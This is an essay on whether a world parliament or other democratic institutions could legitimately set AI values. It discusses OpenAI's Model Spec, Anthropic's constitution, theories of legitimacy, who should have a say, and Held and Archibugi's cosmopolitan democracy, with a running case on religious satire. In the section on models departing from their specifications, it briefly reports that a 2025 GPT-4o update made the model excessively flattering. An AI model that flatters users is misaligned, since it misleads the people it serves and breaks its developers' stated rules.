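# Cosmopolitan democracy and a world parliament as sources of legitimate values for AI

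## How AI values are set and what would make them legitimate

Cosmopolitan democracy is a proposal by the political theorists David Held and Daniele Archibugi to add regional and global democratic institutions to those of existing states, without founding a world state. A world parliament would represent the world's people, not their governments, and could make binding decisions. Advocates of such institutions have mostly had cross-border problems in mind. *Global Democracy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists climate change, the spread of nuclear weapons and financial markets. The behaviour of AI systems is a newer candidate for such institutions to address, since more than a billion people now use AI and a handful of companies decide what their assistants will help with, what they will refuse and how they will answer by default.

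Value-setting is the choice of the aims, limits and default behaviours that a company trains and instructs an AI system to follow. It happens in a fairly definite sequence, which matters to anyone who wants someone other than the company to make that choice.

### From a document to an assistant

A language model starts as a program that predicts the next word, trained on a vast body of text from the web. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes how developers then train the model on questions paired with answers, so that it learns to follow instructions, and afterwards train it towards a set of objectives, such as being helpful or declining illegal requests. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several of the model's answers to the same request and mark the better ones, and the company adjusts the model towards those. Increasingly, companies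 use a model instead of people to produce this training data. They prompt it to answer in line with a written list of objectives, then train on the contrast between those answers and unguided ones. Both methods require someone to choose the objectives first, and the largest developers now publish documents that set out their choices.

OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from May 2024. The latest revision, of 29 October 2026, organises it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes an internal drafting process. Any employee may comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. Outsiders can send feedback and publish criticism, and OpenAI credits such feedback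 with many changes. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company is again asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck. This is consultation, because OpenAI's staff decide what to do with the replies.

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The current text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), is dated 21 January 2026. Its title page lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and also credits Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan, Holden Karnofsky, "several Claude models" and many further contributors. The page acknowledges external reviewers but lists no approving body. Anthropic treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so all other training and instructions should agree with it. The document is about 20,000 words long and is used in both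 main phases of later training, supervised learning and reinforcement learning, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*. In Briefly's *A Q&A with Amanda Askell*, Askell describes one technique in which the model generates situations where the constitution might apply, works out what it would recommend in each, and then trains on the results.

Anthropic expects to revise Claude's constitution as its understanding improves, which raises the question of who must agree to changes. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz would accept a promise that Anthropic will always consult Askell and the newest Claude Opus model about a change, and will say so publicly if it overrides either. This is less demanding than an amendment to the United States constitution, which three quarters of the states must ratify, and it would keep the decision inside the company.

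In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a comparison of the old and new Model Specs, Mowshowitz (2026) characterises OpenAI's approach as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. This difference matters less for legitimacy than it might seem, because a company that cultivates a model's judgment still chooses which judgment to cultivate.

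After a model is trained, a business customer, which OpenAI calls a "developer", can build an application on it and give it standing instructions. The people who use the application then add their own. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Developers direct applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer.

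The finished model can depart from the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, although the Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI gives several reasons for such gaps. Training may lag behind a new text, it can accidentally instil unwanted behaviour, it never covers every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new cases. A world parliament that took over drafting these documents would face the same difficulty, because it could decide what an assistant ought to do but would still depend on engineers to make the assistant do it.

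How much outsiders can learn about this varies. In a September 2025 survey of the public documentation for six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, Chalkidis found that it was often unclear who had decided on the objectives, and that developers rarely specified which objective should take priority when two conflicted. OpenAI's account of its process and Anthropic's list of authors have since filled part of the gap for those two companies, and what they describe is colleagues consulting each other.

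### Fixed limits, defaults and what users may change

Some of the value decisions in a company's rulebook bind everybody, while others don't bind anyone who objects to them, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole rulebook as one act of power. OpenAI's Spec is the more explicit on this point. Its October 2025 version gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels prevail over lower ones (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz found this chain of command fundamentally unchanged in the 2026 revision.

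| Level | Source of the instruction | Who can set it aside | Example from the 2025 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec alone | Nobody, in any conversation | No hateful content against protected groups, including religious ones |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a message to the model | OpenAI | No erotica or extreme gore outside contexts such as science, news or art |
| Developer | Business customers, or a default in the Spec | Business customers, explicitly | No definitive medical, legal or financial advice |
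| User | Users, or a default in the Spec | Users and business customers, explicitly | An objective point of view; no gratuitous abuse of individuals |
| Guideline | The Spec | Users and business customers, even by implication | No swearing, unless someone asks for a realistic pirate |

The rules in the top two rows are fixed limits. OpenAI keeps them few and mostly prohibitive, and reserves them for matters such as catastrophic risk, physical harm and breaches of law. The rules in the lower rows are defaults, which apply until someone entitled to change them does so. OpenAI determines what users may change by deciding which row each rule belongs in. In the 2026 revision, for example, it moved the rule on controlling the side effects of the model's actions from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regretted the move, though it may matter little in practice given what users could already do.

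Developers can also limit users' freedom. Their instructions outrank those of users, so they can remove choices that the Spec would have left open. OpenAI accepts this because it expects developers who are too restrictive to lose customers in an open market.

One hard case is a request for a satire of a religion when no business customer has given the assistant instructions on the subject. Should an assistant that people use all over the world write the satire?

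No fixed limit in the 2025 text rules out religious satire. The root-level rule covers slurs, insults and language that demeans or dehumanises a protected group, including a religious one. Satire can mock a doctrine, a ritual or a wealthy clergy without showing the contempt for believers that this rule targets. The lower-level rules favour helping. The assistant should go along with creative requests without imposing an objective viewpoint on them, and a user can lift the default rule against gratuitous abuse (one of OpenAI's examples has the assistant mock a short, balding professor at his own request). OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the announcement of an earlier revision in February 2025, had already endorsed the freedom to "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". A school could still switch such help off in its own application. The satire case is therefore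 about what the assistant should do by default, when nobody has settled the matter in advance.

However, many believers would regard ridicule of a prophet as ridicule of themselves, so they would read the fixed ban on demeaning language as already covering much religious satire. Whoever interprets the ban therefore also decides much of the default. The 2026 revision adds a default of following relevant social norms, but for religious satire this only shifts the disagreement to whose norms apply, because societies differ sharply on mocking the sacred.

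OpenAI's own principles also prevent it from adopting a different default for each country. In its direct consumer products, including ChatGPT, it has committed not to let localisation override anything above guideline level, except to comply with the law. The feelings of a religious majority could therefore change the assistant's behaviour in a country only if they had been put into law, for example as a blasphemy statute.

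### Legitimacy, the demos and the democratic deficit

Legitimacy can mean the right to make decisions for others (the normative sense) or people's belief that such a right exists (the sociological sense). Either can occur without the other. People may trust a company because its product is good, but their trust would not be evidence that the company has the right to decide how AI assistants around the world treat religion. A fair assembly might have that right even if hardly anyone believed it did.

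Political scientists also distinguish between input legitimacy, which depends on who took part in a decision and on what terms, and output legitimacy, which depends on how well the decision serves the people who live with it. AI companies have a better claim to output legitimacy, because they have the expertise, see how people use their systems, and can correct a mistake faster than a legislature could. That claim is strong where nearly everyone agrees on what a good result would be, as with refusing to give instructions for making a nerve agent.

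It has much less in the satire case. If the assistant helps a dissident ridicule the clerics who govern her, one person may consider the text a success and another an injury to his faith. Judging the default by its results requires first choosing what counts as a good result, which again raises the question of who decides. OpenAI concedes something close to this when it explains that clever models still need a Spec because they often work where "there is no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree".

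OpenAI responds by leaving as much as possible to users. It argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's own idea of the social good, OpenAI would be adjudicating morality on a very broad scale. Leaving choices to users shrinks the problem but cannot remove it, because a default must have some content before anyone changes it, and the limits on what users may change are themselves value decisions. The company's aims are also not purely public, since the goals that open the Spec include protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. One of the Spec's highest principles is that "humanity should be in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped, but no institution yet exists through which humanity could exercise that control.

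In a democracy, decisions belong to the demos, the group of people entitled to decide together by democratic means. For about two centuries, most people have taken the demos to be the citizens of a state. *Global Democracy* describes how decisions that cross borders cast doubt on this assumption, and defines the global democratic deficit as the gap between those who make transnational rules and the individuals who live under them without a say. Three things widen this gap: procedures that outsiders cannot follow, problems too large for any one state, and doubt about who "the people" are when a decision crosses borders.

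The entry counts private bodies among the makers of such rules and notes that states typically have no direct say in them. This gives AI companies a weaker claim to legitimacy than an organisation like the World Trade Organization, where a citizen's government at least has a seat. One objection is that an assistant is a product, and users who dislike its defaults can change them or go elsewhere. The entry doubts that states' ability to leave an international organisation removes its democratic deficit, just as a right to emigrate doesn't make a government democratic. Whether the comparison holds for a product depends on why people should have a say in AI values, and on which people should have it.

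National institutions can provide only part of the missing legitimacy. A parliament can bind a company within its own territory, but it answers to its own voters. If the legislature of the country where a company is headquartered set the default on satire, that country's voters would be deciding for everyone else. A treaty among governments would spread the decision more widely, but it would not democratically represent the people of the roughly half of all states that *Global Democracy* counts as undemocratic. Could democratic institutions above the state provide the missing legitimacy?

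## Why people should have a say in AI values, and which people

A company that no longer wanted to decide by itself how its assistant treats religion could hire moral philosophers, lawyers and scholars of religion and follow their advice, without turning to the public. So anyone who wants a democratic institution to set the assistant's default on religious satire has to explain what a vote would add to good advice and whose votes should count.

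### Intrinsic and instrumental reasons

*Global Democracy* divides the arguments for democracy beyond the state into intrinsic and instrumental ones. The intrinsic arguments are that people are entitled to a share in decisions, whatever the results, and the instrumental ones are that democracy brings better results than the alternatives.

The most common intrinsic argument appeals to equal standing. It starts from the cosmopolitan idea that every person matters equally, and matters to everyone, not only to compatriots. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco and a teacher in Jakarta disagree about whether an AI assistant should mock a prophet on request, and only the engineer can influence how it behaves. This arrangement gives the teacher's judgment no weight, which would be a reason to object even if the engineer's view were better.

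Autonomy, the ability to direct one's own life, is a more limited reason to give people a say. It primarily supports letting each user choose, and supports a vote only on what users cannot settle individually, such as the fixed limits and the initial content of the defaults. Republican political theorists add an argument from non-domination, which holds that a person is unfree when someone else can interfere with her choices at will, even if he never does. For example, if a company can revise its assistant to stop writing satire whenever it likes, users who want satire have no protection, however well the company has behaved so far.

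As an instrumental argument, the entry cites the political theorist John Dryzek, who argues that a wider range of perspectives makes a correct decision more likely. People who live with religious tension know things that the drafters of a rulebook may not, such as which kinds of jokes tend to precede riots. Voting can also help correct errors, because a company may never recognize a default as a mistake if it bothers only people who buy nothing from the company.

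A further instrumental argument, that people comply more readily with rules they helped to make, is weaker for AI. Scholars in the tradition of the philosopher John Dewey apply it to problems like climate change, where millions of people have to change what they do. An AI model follows its default whether or not anyone has agreed to it, so compliance would matter mainly for the companies and governments that had to carry out a world assembly's decisions.

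### Could experts decide instead?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, compare democratic approaches with what they call epistocratic ones, in which moral theories or recognised experts determine what an AI system may do. They note that training on human ratings or a written constitution is a technique for getting values into a model, whether those values come from a panel of professors or a referendum. Using human raters therefore doesn't by itself make a model's values democratic.

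The default needs a special justification because reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter and how much, whether moral questions have a single right answer, and how anyone could find it. Proof from experts that an assistant ought to write the satire would justify the default, but they can't provide it. Steingrüber and Baum call this lack of justification a "justificatory gap". Advocates of democracy propose to fill it with a political justification, arguing that the default is legitimate because everyone concerned had a say in it.

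A democratic procedure might also produce better values. One argument for this is that people know their own good better than experts do. Steingrüber and Baum reply that its defenders would have to show that participation leaves people better off, and explain votes like Brexit, in which people seem to many observers to have harmed themselves. Another argument uses Condorcet's jury theorem: if each voter is more likely than not to be right, and voters judge independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the electorate grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time among three voters and about 98% of the time among 101.

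Real electorates rarely meet these conditions. Most people learn their views on religion from family, clergy and friends, so their judgments are far from independent. And if voters are wrong more often than right, the theorem implies that the majority in a large electorate will almost certainly be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote among themselves and claim the same benefit. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which fits badly with the doubt about correct answers that led people to democracy.

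They find an argument from coercion more promising. An assistant that refuses, because of its values, to buy meat for its user doesn't command her to do anything. It does limit what she can do, and the people who chose its values are the ones limiting her. This would favour democracy over expert rule if four propositions held:

1. AI values can coerce users.
2. Such coercion would be unjustified.
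3. A democratic procedure could justify it.
4. Rule by experts could not prevent the illegitimate coercion.

Steingrüber and Baum see problems with all four. Whether an assistant coerces its user depends on her alternatives. If she can easily use another assistant or buy the meat herself, she is as free as the customer of a vegan supermarket who can shop elsewhere. She loses that freedom if one assistant becomes the standard way to shop. So experts could prevent coercion too, as long as several systems with different values remain available for every purpose.

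Experts might also justify their choices without a vote, by using a rule for acting under moral uncertainty. Under one such rule, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", they multiply the value that each moral view gives an option by their confidence in that view, add up the results and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose a panel has 60% confidence in a view on which writing the satire is worth 10 points, and 40% in a view on which it is worth −20, while refusing is worth 0 on both. Writing scores 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the assistant should refuse. If writing is worth −10 on the second view, it scores +2 and the assistant should help. The result depends on how the panel weighs an offence against the sacred against the value of free expression, which is what people were disagreeing about, so the rule gives outsiders no reason to accept the panel's numbers.

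The democratic side has a similar difficulty, because any voting procedure relies on norms, such as the equality of voters, that some of the people affected may reject. A vote on the procedure would need a procedure of its own. Steingrüber and Baum also worry that what everyone can agree on may be too little to regulate an AI system. If someone then adds norms that not everyone accepts, there is again a risk of illegitimate coercion.

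They conclude that purely expert and purely democratic approaches may both be insufficient. For at least some applications, the best approach may be to combine expert judgment with targeted public participation, along with safeguards against AI monopolies and against systems whose values are too uniform. They leave the question of when and how to combine the two to future research.

Competition between assistants helps less in the satire case than in the meat case, because it protects people who want something from an assistant. A believer who objects to satire that other people request has no provider to leave. Even for users, the right to leave can be a poor substitute for a say. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept it as an alternative only in large, anonymous groups where speaking up is easy, and only when the decision need not reflect people's interests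 in a complex way. A company can infer from a cancelled subscription that something was wrong, but not what the problem was.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would also not give experts extra votes. They argue that technical knowledge helps people judge whether a measure will achieve its goal but doesn't entitle them to represent anyone else's interests, so experts should gain influence by persuading those who vote. This suggests that engineers should tell an assembly how reliably an AI model distinguishes mockery of a doctrine from abuse of its followers, but have no special say in how much either one matters. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, writing for the IMF, likewise wants citizens to have a voice alongside expert regulation, including in international institutions.

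### The missing mandate of technology companies

In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eva Erman and Markus Furendal, political scientists at Stockholm University, divide the question of what democratic control of AI would require into three parts: what should be under democratic control, who should have a say, and how this should happen. They hold that the answers depend on why we value democracy.

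*Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (Erman and Furendal, 2024) argues that legitimacy requires at least a "democratic minimum". An earlier essay, *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’* (Erman and Furendal, 2023), describes such a threshold: the people affected by decisions have an opportunity to take part in making them as equals. Erman and Furendal think the goals of AI development should be governed as well as the means, because judging a measure only by its results treats those goals as already settled.

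That essay also explains how a large population could do this without voting on everything. Citizens directly authorise some bodies, such as a parliament, to set the overall aims and make binding law. Those bodies then delegate administrative decisions to what Erman and Furendal call mandated entities, such as agencies. This forms a "chain of legitimacy" from the people affected to the people who decide. The European Union and Microsoft profess much the same values for AI, including fairness and reliability or the prevention of harm, but only the EU's rules trace back to a public, namely its citizens. Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, therefore consider robust legal frameworks essential.

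Erman and Furendal also mention the EU's hope for a "Brussels effect", by which European law would set the standard for the rest of the world. That law would get its legitimacy only from European voters, so by the essay's threshold everyone else would lack a say.

In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal say they think companies could not close the gap themselves by consulting the public more widely. They accept that companies have epistemic authority, because people trust their judgment about the technology, and market authority, which comes from economic power. But neither gives companies permission to decide for other people. A "democratic agent" has that permission, either from voters or by delegation from a body that voters chose. Even a company that faithfully passed on citizens' concerns would not qualify, because nobody authorised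 it to speak for them.

A company might still become what they call an "agent of democracy" by strengthening democratic values such as transparency and inclusion in its own decisions. OpenAI's requests for public comment on the Model Spec would be an example, if they are more than an effort to win trust. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* reports criticisms that AI companies keep control of the agenda in their public consultations and aren't bound by the public's conclusions.

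This argument is strong against the present arrangement, but it doesn't exclude companies permanently. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, is a private organisation with a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal expect such delegation to go to civil society groups and perhaps to bodies with scientific standing, and they consider the prospects for companies bleak. But on their own account, companies lack a mandate, and an authorised assembly could give them one. If the assembly set the aims and kept the power to overrule, a company that drafted the detailed rules would have a link to the public that it now lacks.

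### A vote cannot decide who may vote

Erman and Furendal sometimes give a say to the people affected by decisions and sometimes to the people who must comply with them. The two groups can be very different, and democratic procedure cannot choose between them, because a group cannot vote until something else has settled who belongs to it. This is called the boundary problem.

Arrhenius gives an everyday example in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only city residents could vote, although many people from the suburbs drove in regularly and thought they should have had a vote too. A referendum on who should vote would not have helped, because someone would first have had to decide who could vote in that one, and so on without end. Likewise, if OpenAI polled its users on religious satire, the poll could not show that users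 were the right people to ask.

Frederick Whelan, who wrote the pioneering article on the problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot solve it, and Robert Dahl, a leading theorist of democracy, largely agreed. Arrhenius is less pessimistic. He distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal, such as a fair distribution of power. The method needs a group to start from, and we can use the ideal to decide which group that should be. We can judge the ideal itself by argument, as we judge any other moral principle. So the regress means that we can't settle membership by voting, but one answer may still be better than another.

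### Everyone affected, or everyone subject

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In 2007, the political theorist Robert Goodin gave the principle its most expansive form, which includes everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. He reasoned that whom a decision actually affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are, so actual effects can't determine who should vote. Taken strictly, this version would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

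*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but objects that the principle then cannot do its original job of drawing boundaries. *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos* (2012) disagrees and defends a version limited to people actually affected.

Another objection is that being affected by a decision doesn't always seem to entitle someone to a say in it. In an example from ANU's *Thesis Proposal Review*, Sherlock bets Mycroft £500 that Mary will accept John's marriage proposal. Her answer will affect Sherlock, but that gives him no right to a say in it. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* restricts the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination, which excludes Sherlock's interest in the bet. But people must then agree on which interests are essential, and they often disagree about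 this in religious matters.

Despite these problems, the principle explains well why borders matter less than they once did. Democracies have long let people vote together because they live near one another. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) argues that this practice was appealing because neighbours could be fairly certain of having frequent, deep and wide-ranging dealings with one another. People who live far apart can now have such dealings too. A person in Lagos may use an AI assistant designed in California every day for her work, her health and her prayers, and have less to do with the people next door.

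Under the narrower all-subjected principle, everyone bound by a rule should have a say in making it, but people whose interests it only affects are not entitled to one. *Global Democracy* illustrates the difference with a country outside the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's rules don't bind that country's citizens, but the tariff system the WTO regulates still affects them.

The all-subjected principle also applies across borders. States claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism, so *Proximity Principle, Adieu* concludes that many foreigners should have a vote on at least those laws. The main objection to the principle is that it ignores serious harm to people who are not bound by any rule. For example, a village downstream of a foreign dam may lose its water without having to obey the dam's owner.

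With AI, it is also hard to say whom a default binds, since many users can change it. If people are subject to a rule only when they are coerced, Steingrüber and Baum's point about alternatives applies again, and a user who can choose among several good assistants is hardly subject to any of them. If people are subject to a rule whenever an assistant applies it to their requests, then every user is subject to it. Which reading is right depends partly on whether a company's power over users resembles a government's rule over citizens.

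### Votes in proportion to stakes

Both principles sort people into those who have a say and those who don't. Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead propose that a person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Equal votes are then right for national elections, where citizens have roughly equal stakes. People with no stake get no vote, and a choice that concerns only one person is that person's alone to make. Brighouse and Fleurbaey therefore support some kind of world government for issues with worldwide consequences.

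A stake, in their sense, is the difference a decision makes to how well someone's life goes. Let *I*(*x*) stand for how well a person's interests fare under option *x*, and let *f* be a function that can give extra importance to improvements for people who are badly off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, the weight of that person's vote is the size of the difference between *f*(*I*(*x*)) and *f*(*I*(*y*)). Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove that if everyone votes according to their own interests, the winner is the option with the higher total of *f*(*I*) across all voters. This is because each vote weighs as much as the voter stands to gain or lose, so counting the votes adds up the gains and losses.

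Suppose a willing assistant would benefit 100 users by one unit each and harm 20 believers by six units each. The users would win by 100 to 20 if votes were equal, but lose by 100 to 120 if votes were weighted by how much each person stands to gain or lose. Weighting votes this way protects a minority that has a lot at stake against a majority that hardly cares, and it prevents cycles in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

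Someone has to decide that the harm to each believer is six units. Brighouse and Fleurbaey measure stakes with the help of a theory of justice, and they hold that feeling strongly about an issue does not normally earn anyone extra power. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, object that people disagree about justice and should settle such disagreements together. Building one conception of justice into the weights takes that decision away from voters before they vote. Angell and Huseby also point out that disadvantaged people might use their extra votes for policies that make injustice worse.

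The formula compares how a person fares under the two options, and if the difference is tiny, her weight is normally small however poor she is. Angell and Huseby are therefore mistaken in another of their criticisms, that someone badly off would have many votes even on a matter that barely affected her. They reach this conclusion by taking a person's stake to be the distance between her present position and the one that justice entitles her to.

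Their objection about disagreement is harder to answer, but it also applies to their own proposal. They would weight each vote by how much the decision affects the voter's interests, without reference to social justice. They also assume that any reasonable version of the all-affected principle must filter out offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others. Someone would then have to decide whether a believer's wish that nobody mock his prophet is a legitimate interest or a wish to control what other people write, and that decision would largely determine the default.

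### Four people and one satire

The table applies these proposals to the default on religious satire.

| Person | All-affected principle | All-subjected principle | Votes weighted by stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | Has a say | Has a say, unless alternatives make her free of the rule | Usually a small weight, but a large one for a dissident |
| A believer who never uses AI | Has a say if any possible effect counts | Has no say | Little weight for offence alone, more if mockery brings hostility |
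| A citizen of a country where the product is blocked | Has a say if the satire might reach her | Has no say | A small weight on satire, a large one on the blocking |
| An employee of the developer | Has a say, on a broad reading | Has a say only if work rules count | A small weight, with nothing extra for expertise |

The user's claim is the least controversial, but its strength varies. Someone who wants a comic sketch for a party loses little if the assistant declines, while a dissident may have no human collaborator she can safely ask. Weighting by stakes accounts for this difference, but the other two principles, in their simple form, do not. If the dissident keeps the resulting text to herself, she may be the only person with a stake in it, in which case Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle leaves the decision to her without any vote. Once she publishes it, other people may acquire stakes.

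The principles disagree most about the believer. The default doesn't require him to do or refrain from anything, so he is not subject to it. Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, he gets a vote because a satire might circulate and hurt him. Under the version restricted to essential interests, his claim depends more on his circumstances. If he belongs to a small minority, and mass-produced mockery would make it dangerous to wear religious dress in public, the default affects his ability to live as he chooses. If he belongs to a secure majority and only hates the idea that such texts exist, his claim is much weaker. This distinction seems right, but many believers would say that it assumes a secular view of what can injure a person.

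For the citizen of the country where the product is blocked, the claim to a say depends on the decision. Satire written elsewhere may affect her, much as tariffs affect people outside the World Trade Organization, so the all-affected principle gives her some claim over the default. The block probably matters more to her. If her government imposed it, she has a claim to a say in that government's decision because she is subject to its rule. If the company withdrew from her country, she has a stake in the withdrawal even though she follows none of the company's rules. Brighouse and Fleurbaey insist on measuring stakes separately for each pair of options, which avoids treating the default and the block as a single question.

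Under OpenAI's drafting process, the employee is the only one of the four expressly invited to propose changes from within, but her claim on this question is weak. Her salary and shares may depend on how the public receives the default, but that resembles Sherlock's interest in Mary's answer. She is also subject to the company's authority at work, since she must follow its instructions when she trains the model, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give her a say in how the firm is run for that reason. Being subject to that authority would not entitle her to more influence than the dissident or the frightened believer over what the assistant writes for the world.

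These differences affect which kind of institution could legitimately decide. If only people subject to the decision should have a say, the electorate is the assistant's users, and a council of users might be enough. If people affected by it should have a say too, the electorate must include the believer, and no single country or company's customer base is certain to cover everyone like him. Only a body open to people throughout the world could then include them all, though this assumes that so large a public has enough in common to govern itself. Weighting each person's say by their stake suggests several electorates of different sizes, because different people have the most to lose from a default on satire, a limit on weapons advice, and a school's decision to switch satire off.

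## Held and Archibugi's model of democracy at several levels

Held and Archibugi want each decision to go to a public that roughly matches the people it affects, rather than to one electorate for every question. In *Cosmopolitan Democracy*, they would let citizens take part in world politics "parallel to and independently from the governments of their own states". They developed the idea after the Cold War and edited a book of essays on it in 1995. Held's *Democracy and the Global Order*, from the same year, contains the main philosophical argument. Archibugi's *The Global Commonwealth of Citizens* (2008) is his own book-length version.

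### From autonomy to cosmopolitan law

Held's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People should be free and equal in determining the conditions of their own lives.
2. A democratic state gives them this freedom only so far as the people who take part in its decisions are also the people who live with the results.
3. Globalisation has pulled these two groups apart.
4. People can therefore be free and equal in this sense only if a common law binds every body with power over them, and if they have a say in those bodies, including some above the state.

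Held calls the opening premise the principle of autonomy. Goldblatt's *At the Limits of Political Possibility* quotes the full version from the book. Under it, people have equal rights, and therefore equal obligations, in specifying the political framework that creates and limits their opportunities, as long as they do not use that framework to "negate the rights of others". For example, a majority may tax a minority but may not take away its vote. Lupel's *Tasks of a Global Civil Society* (2005) quotes Held's description of the principle as "autonomy within the constraints of community", meaning that individuals may not pursue their own interests without restraint.

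Held (2003), in *Cosmopolitanism*, draws the principle from the public culture of democracies, which already treat citizens as free and equal, rather than from a theory of human nature. He adds a test of impartiality, which requires a principle to be defensible to anyone who sets aside their own country, group and preferences. Goldblatt reads this as a critique of liberal democracy on its own terms, because liberal democrats who took their own principle seriously would have to demand far more democracy than their states now offer.

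This kind of argument is less persuasive to people who never accepted the principle. According to Lupel, Held himself suggests that the traditions of Rousseau and Marx are not committed to it, and neither are conservative Jewish and Christian traditions. Someone who believes that God has fixed the limits of permissible speech would reject the first premise, no matter which body was proposed to decide whether an AI assistant writes religious satire.

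The claim that globalisation has separated decision-makers from the people their decisions affect rests on evidence from the 1990s. Held (1997), in *Democracy and Globalization*, reports that currency markets were turning over more than a trillion dollars a day. This was more than fifty-five dollars for every dollar of trade in goods and services, up from eleven some fourteen years earlier. A government that wanted to spend its way out of a recession had to consider how those markets would react. Multinational companies had a similar influence on policy because they could move jobs and capital abroad, and governments took account of this whether or not the companies ever did so. Held thinks states have kept a great deal of power but now face different consequences when they use it.

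Archibugi (2004), in *Cosmopolitan Democracy and its Critics*, gives a sharper example. In the 1990s the French government, which had a long democratic tradition, followed its normal procedures in deciding to test nuclear weapons at Mururoa, in the South Pacific. The French public received whatever security the tests brought, while communities in the South Pacific bore the environmental harm. Archibugi suspects that French voters would have felt differently about tests near Paris.

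The two examples support different remedies. Nobody decides what currency markets will do, so a government that wants more freedom from them needs rules on finance, which states could agree among themselves. At Mururoa, identifiable people made a decision that harmed mainly other people, so a demand for representation makes more sense there. An AI company choosing its assistant's values is closer to Mururoa, because a small group of people writes down what the assistant should do and could write something else.

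Held's remedy is "cosmopolitan democratic law", a set of rights and obligations that would bind local councils, states, regional bodies and global institutions. The term goes back to Immanuel Kant. Moya (2022), in *Autonomía y subsidiariedad*, explains that Kant distinguished law within a state, law between states, and cosmopolitan law, which governs dealings between individuals and foreign states. Kant also held that people need obey only those external laws to which they could have consented. In Moya's reading, Held likewise puts people before institutions, which at every level are means to people's self-development and hold only delegated sovereignty. Any level exempt from cosmopolitan democratic law could deprive outsiders of the freedom that the other levels protected.

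Three objections apply to this last step. The premises show that people need some control over the bodies that affect them, but not that the control has to be democratic. Archibugi and Held acknowledge that Allen Buchanan, Robert Keohane and Andrew Moravcsik, among others, think international bodies need only become more pluralistic, legitimate and accountable. To answer them, Held also needs the argument from equal standing, which holds that people who can only complain about a decision do not yet count as the equals of those who make it.

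Another objection is that the law could leave voters too little to decide. Held claims to have removed the conflict between democracy and individual rights, because the rights he proposes are the ones people need to govern themselves. Karlsson (2010) disagrees, pointing to the long list of fundamental rights that Held wants a global rule of law to uphold. A longer list lets courts decide more questions that an assembly would otherwise decide.

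Lupel asks who could legitimately found Held's cosmopolitan order. Held's own principles require a non-coercive process based on consent, but many people would not freely choose his system. Without prior agreement, its founders would tend to need coercion. Held proposes a global constitutional convention of states, international organisations, citizen groups and social movements, but someone would have to decide who attends, which raises the boundary problem again.

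### Held's institutional aims

In the short term, Held mostly wants the United Nations to live up to its Charter, put key parts of the human rights conventions into practice and enforce the ban on states using force at their own discretion. In his 1995 book, he also calls for a reformed Security Council and a second UN chamber. He considers such measures helpful but very incomplete, since they would leave the hierarchy of states and the huge inequalities of the world economy almost unchanged.

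The long-term aims of the 1995 book are much more ambitious. Lupel lists a global parliament, an interconnected legal system, an effective international military force, and a "Boundary Court" to settle disputes over whether a matter is local, national, regional or global. By 2003 Held was describing five institutional requirements:

- an authoritative assembly of democratic states and agencies, either a reformed UN General Assembly or a body alongside it
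- regional parliaments, for instance in Latin America and Africa, and a stronger European Union
- public scrutiny of bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund, perhaps by elected supervisors
- referendums across borders on disputed priorities
- a capacity to enforce cosmopolitan law, including peacekeeping

The assembly would deal with matters such as disease, food supply, debt, global warming and weapons of mass destruction. It would mainly pass framework laws, which set aims and standards and leave lower levels to work out the details. Held would allow it to intervene directly only where other levels had failed to protect people in urgent need.

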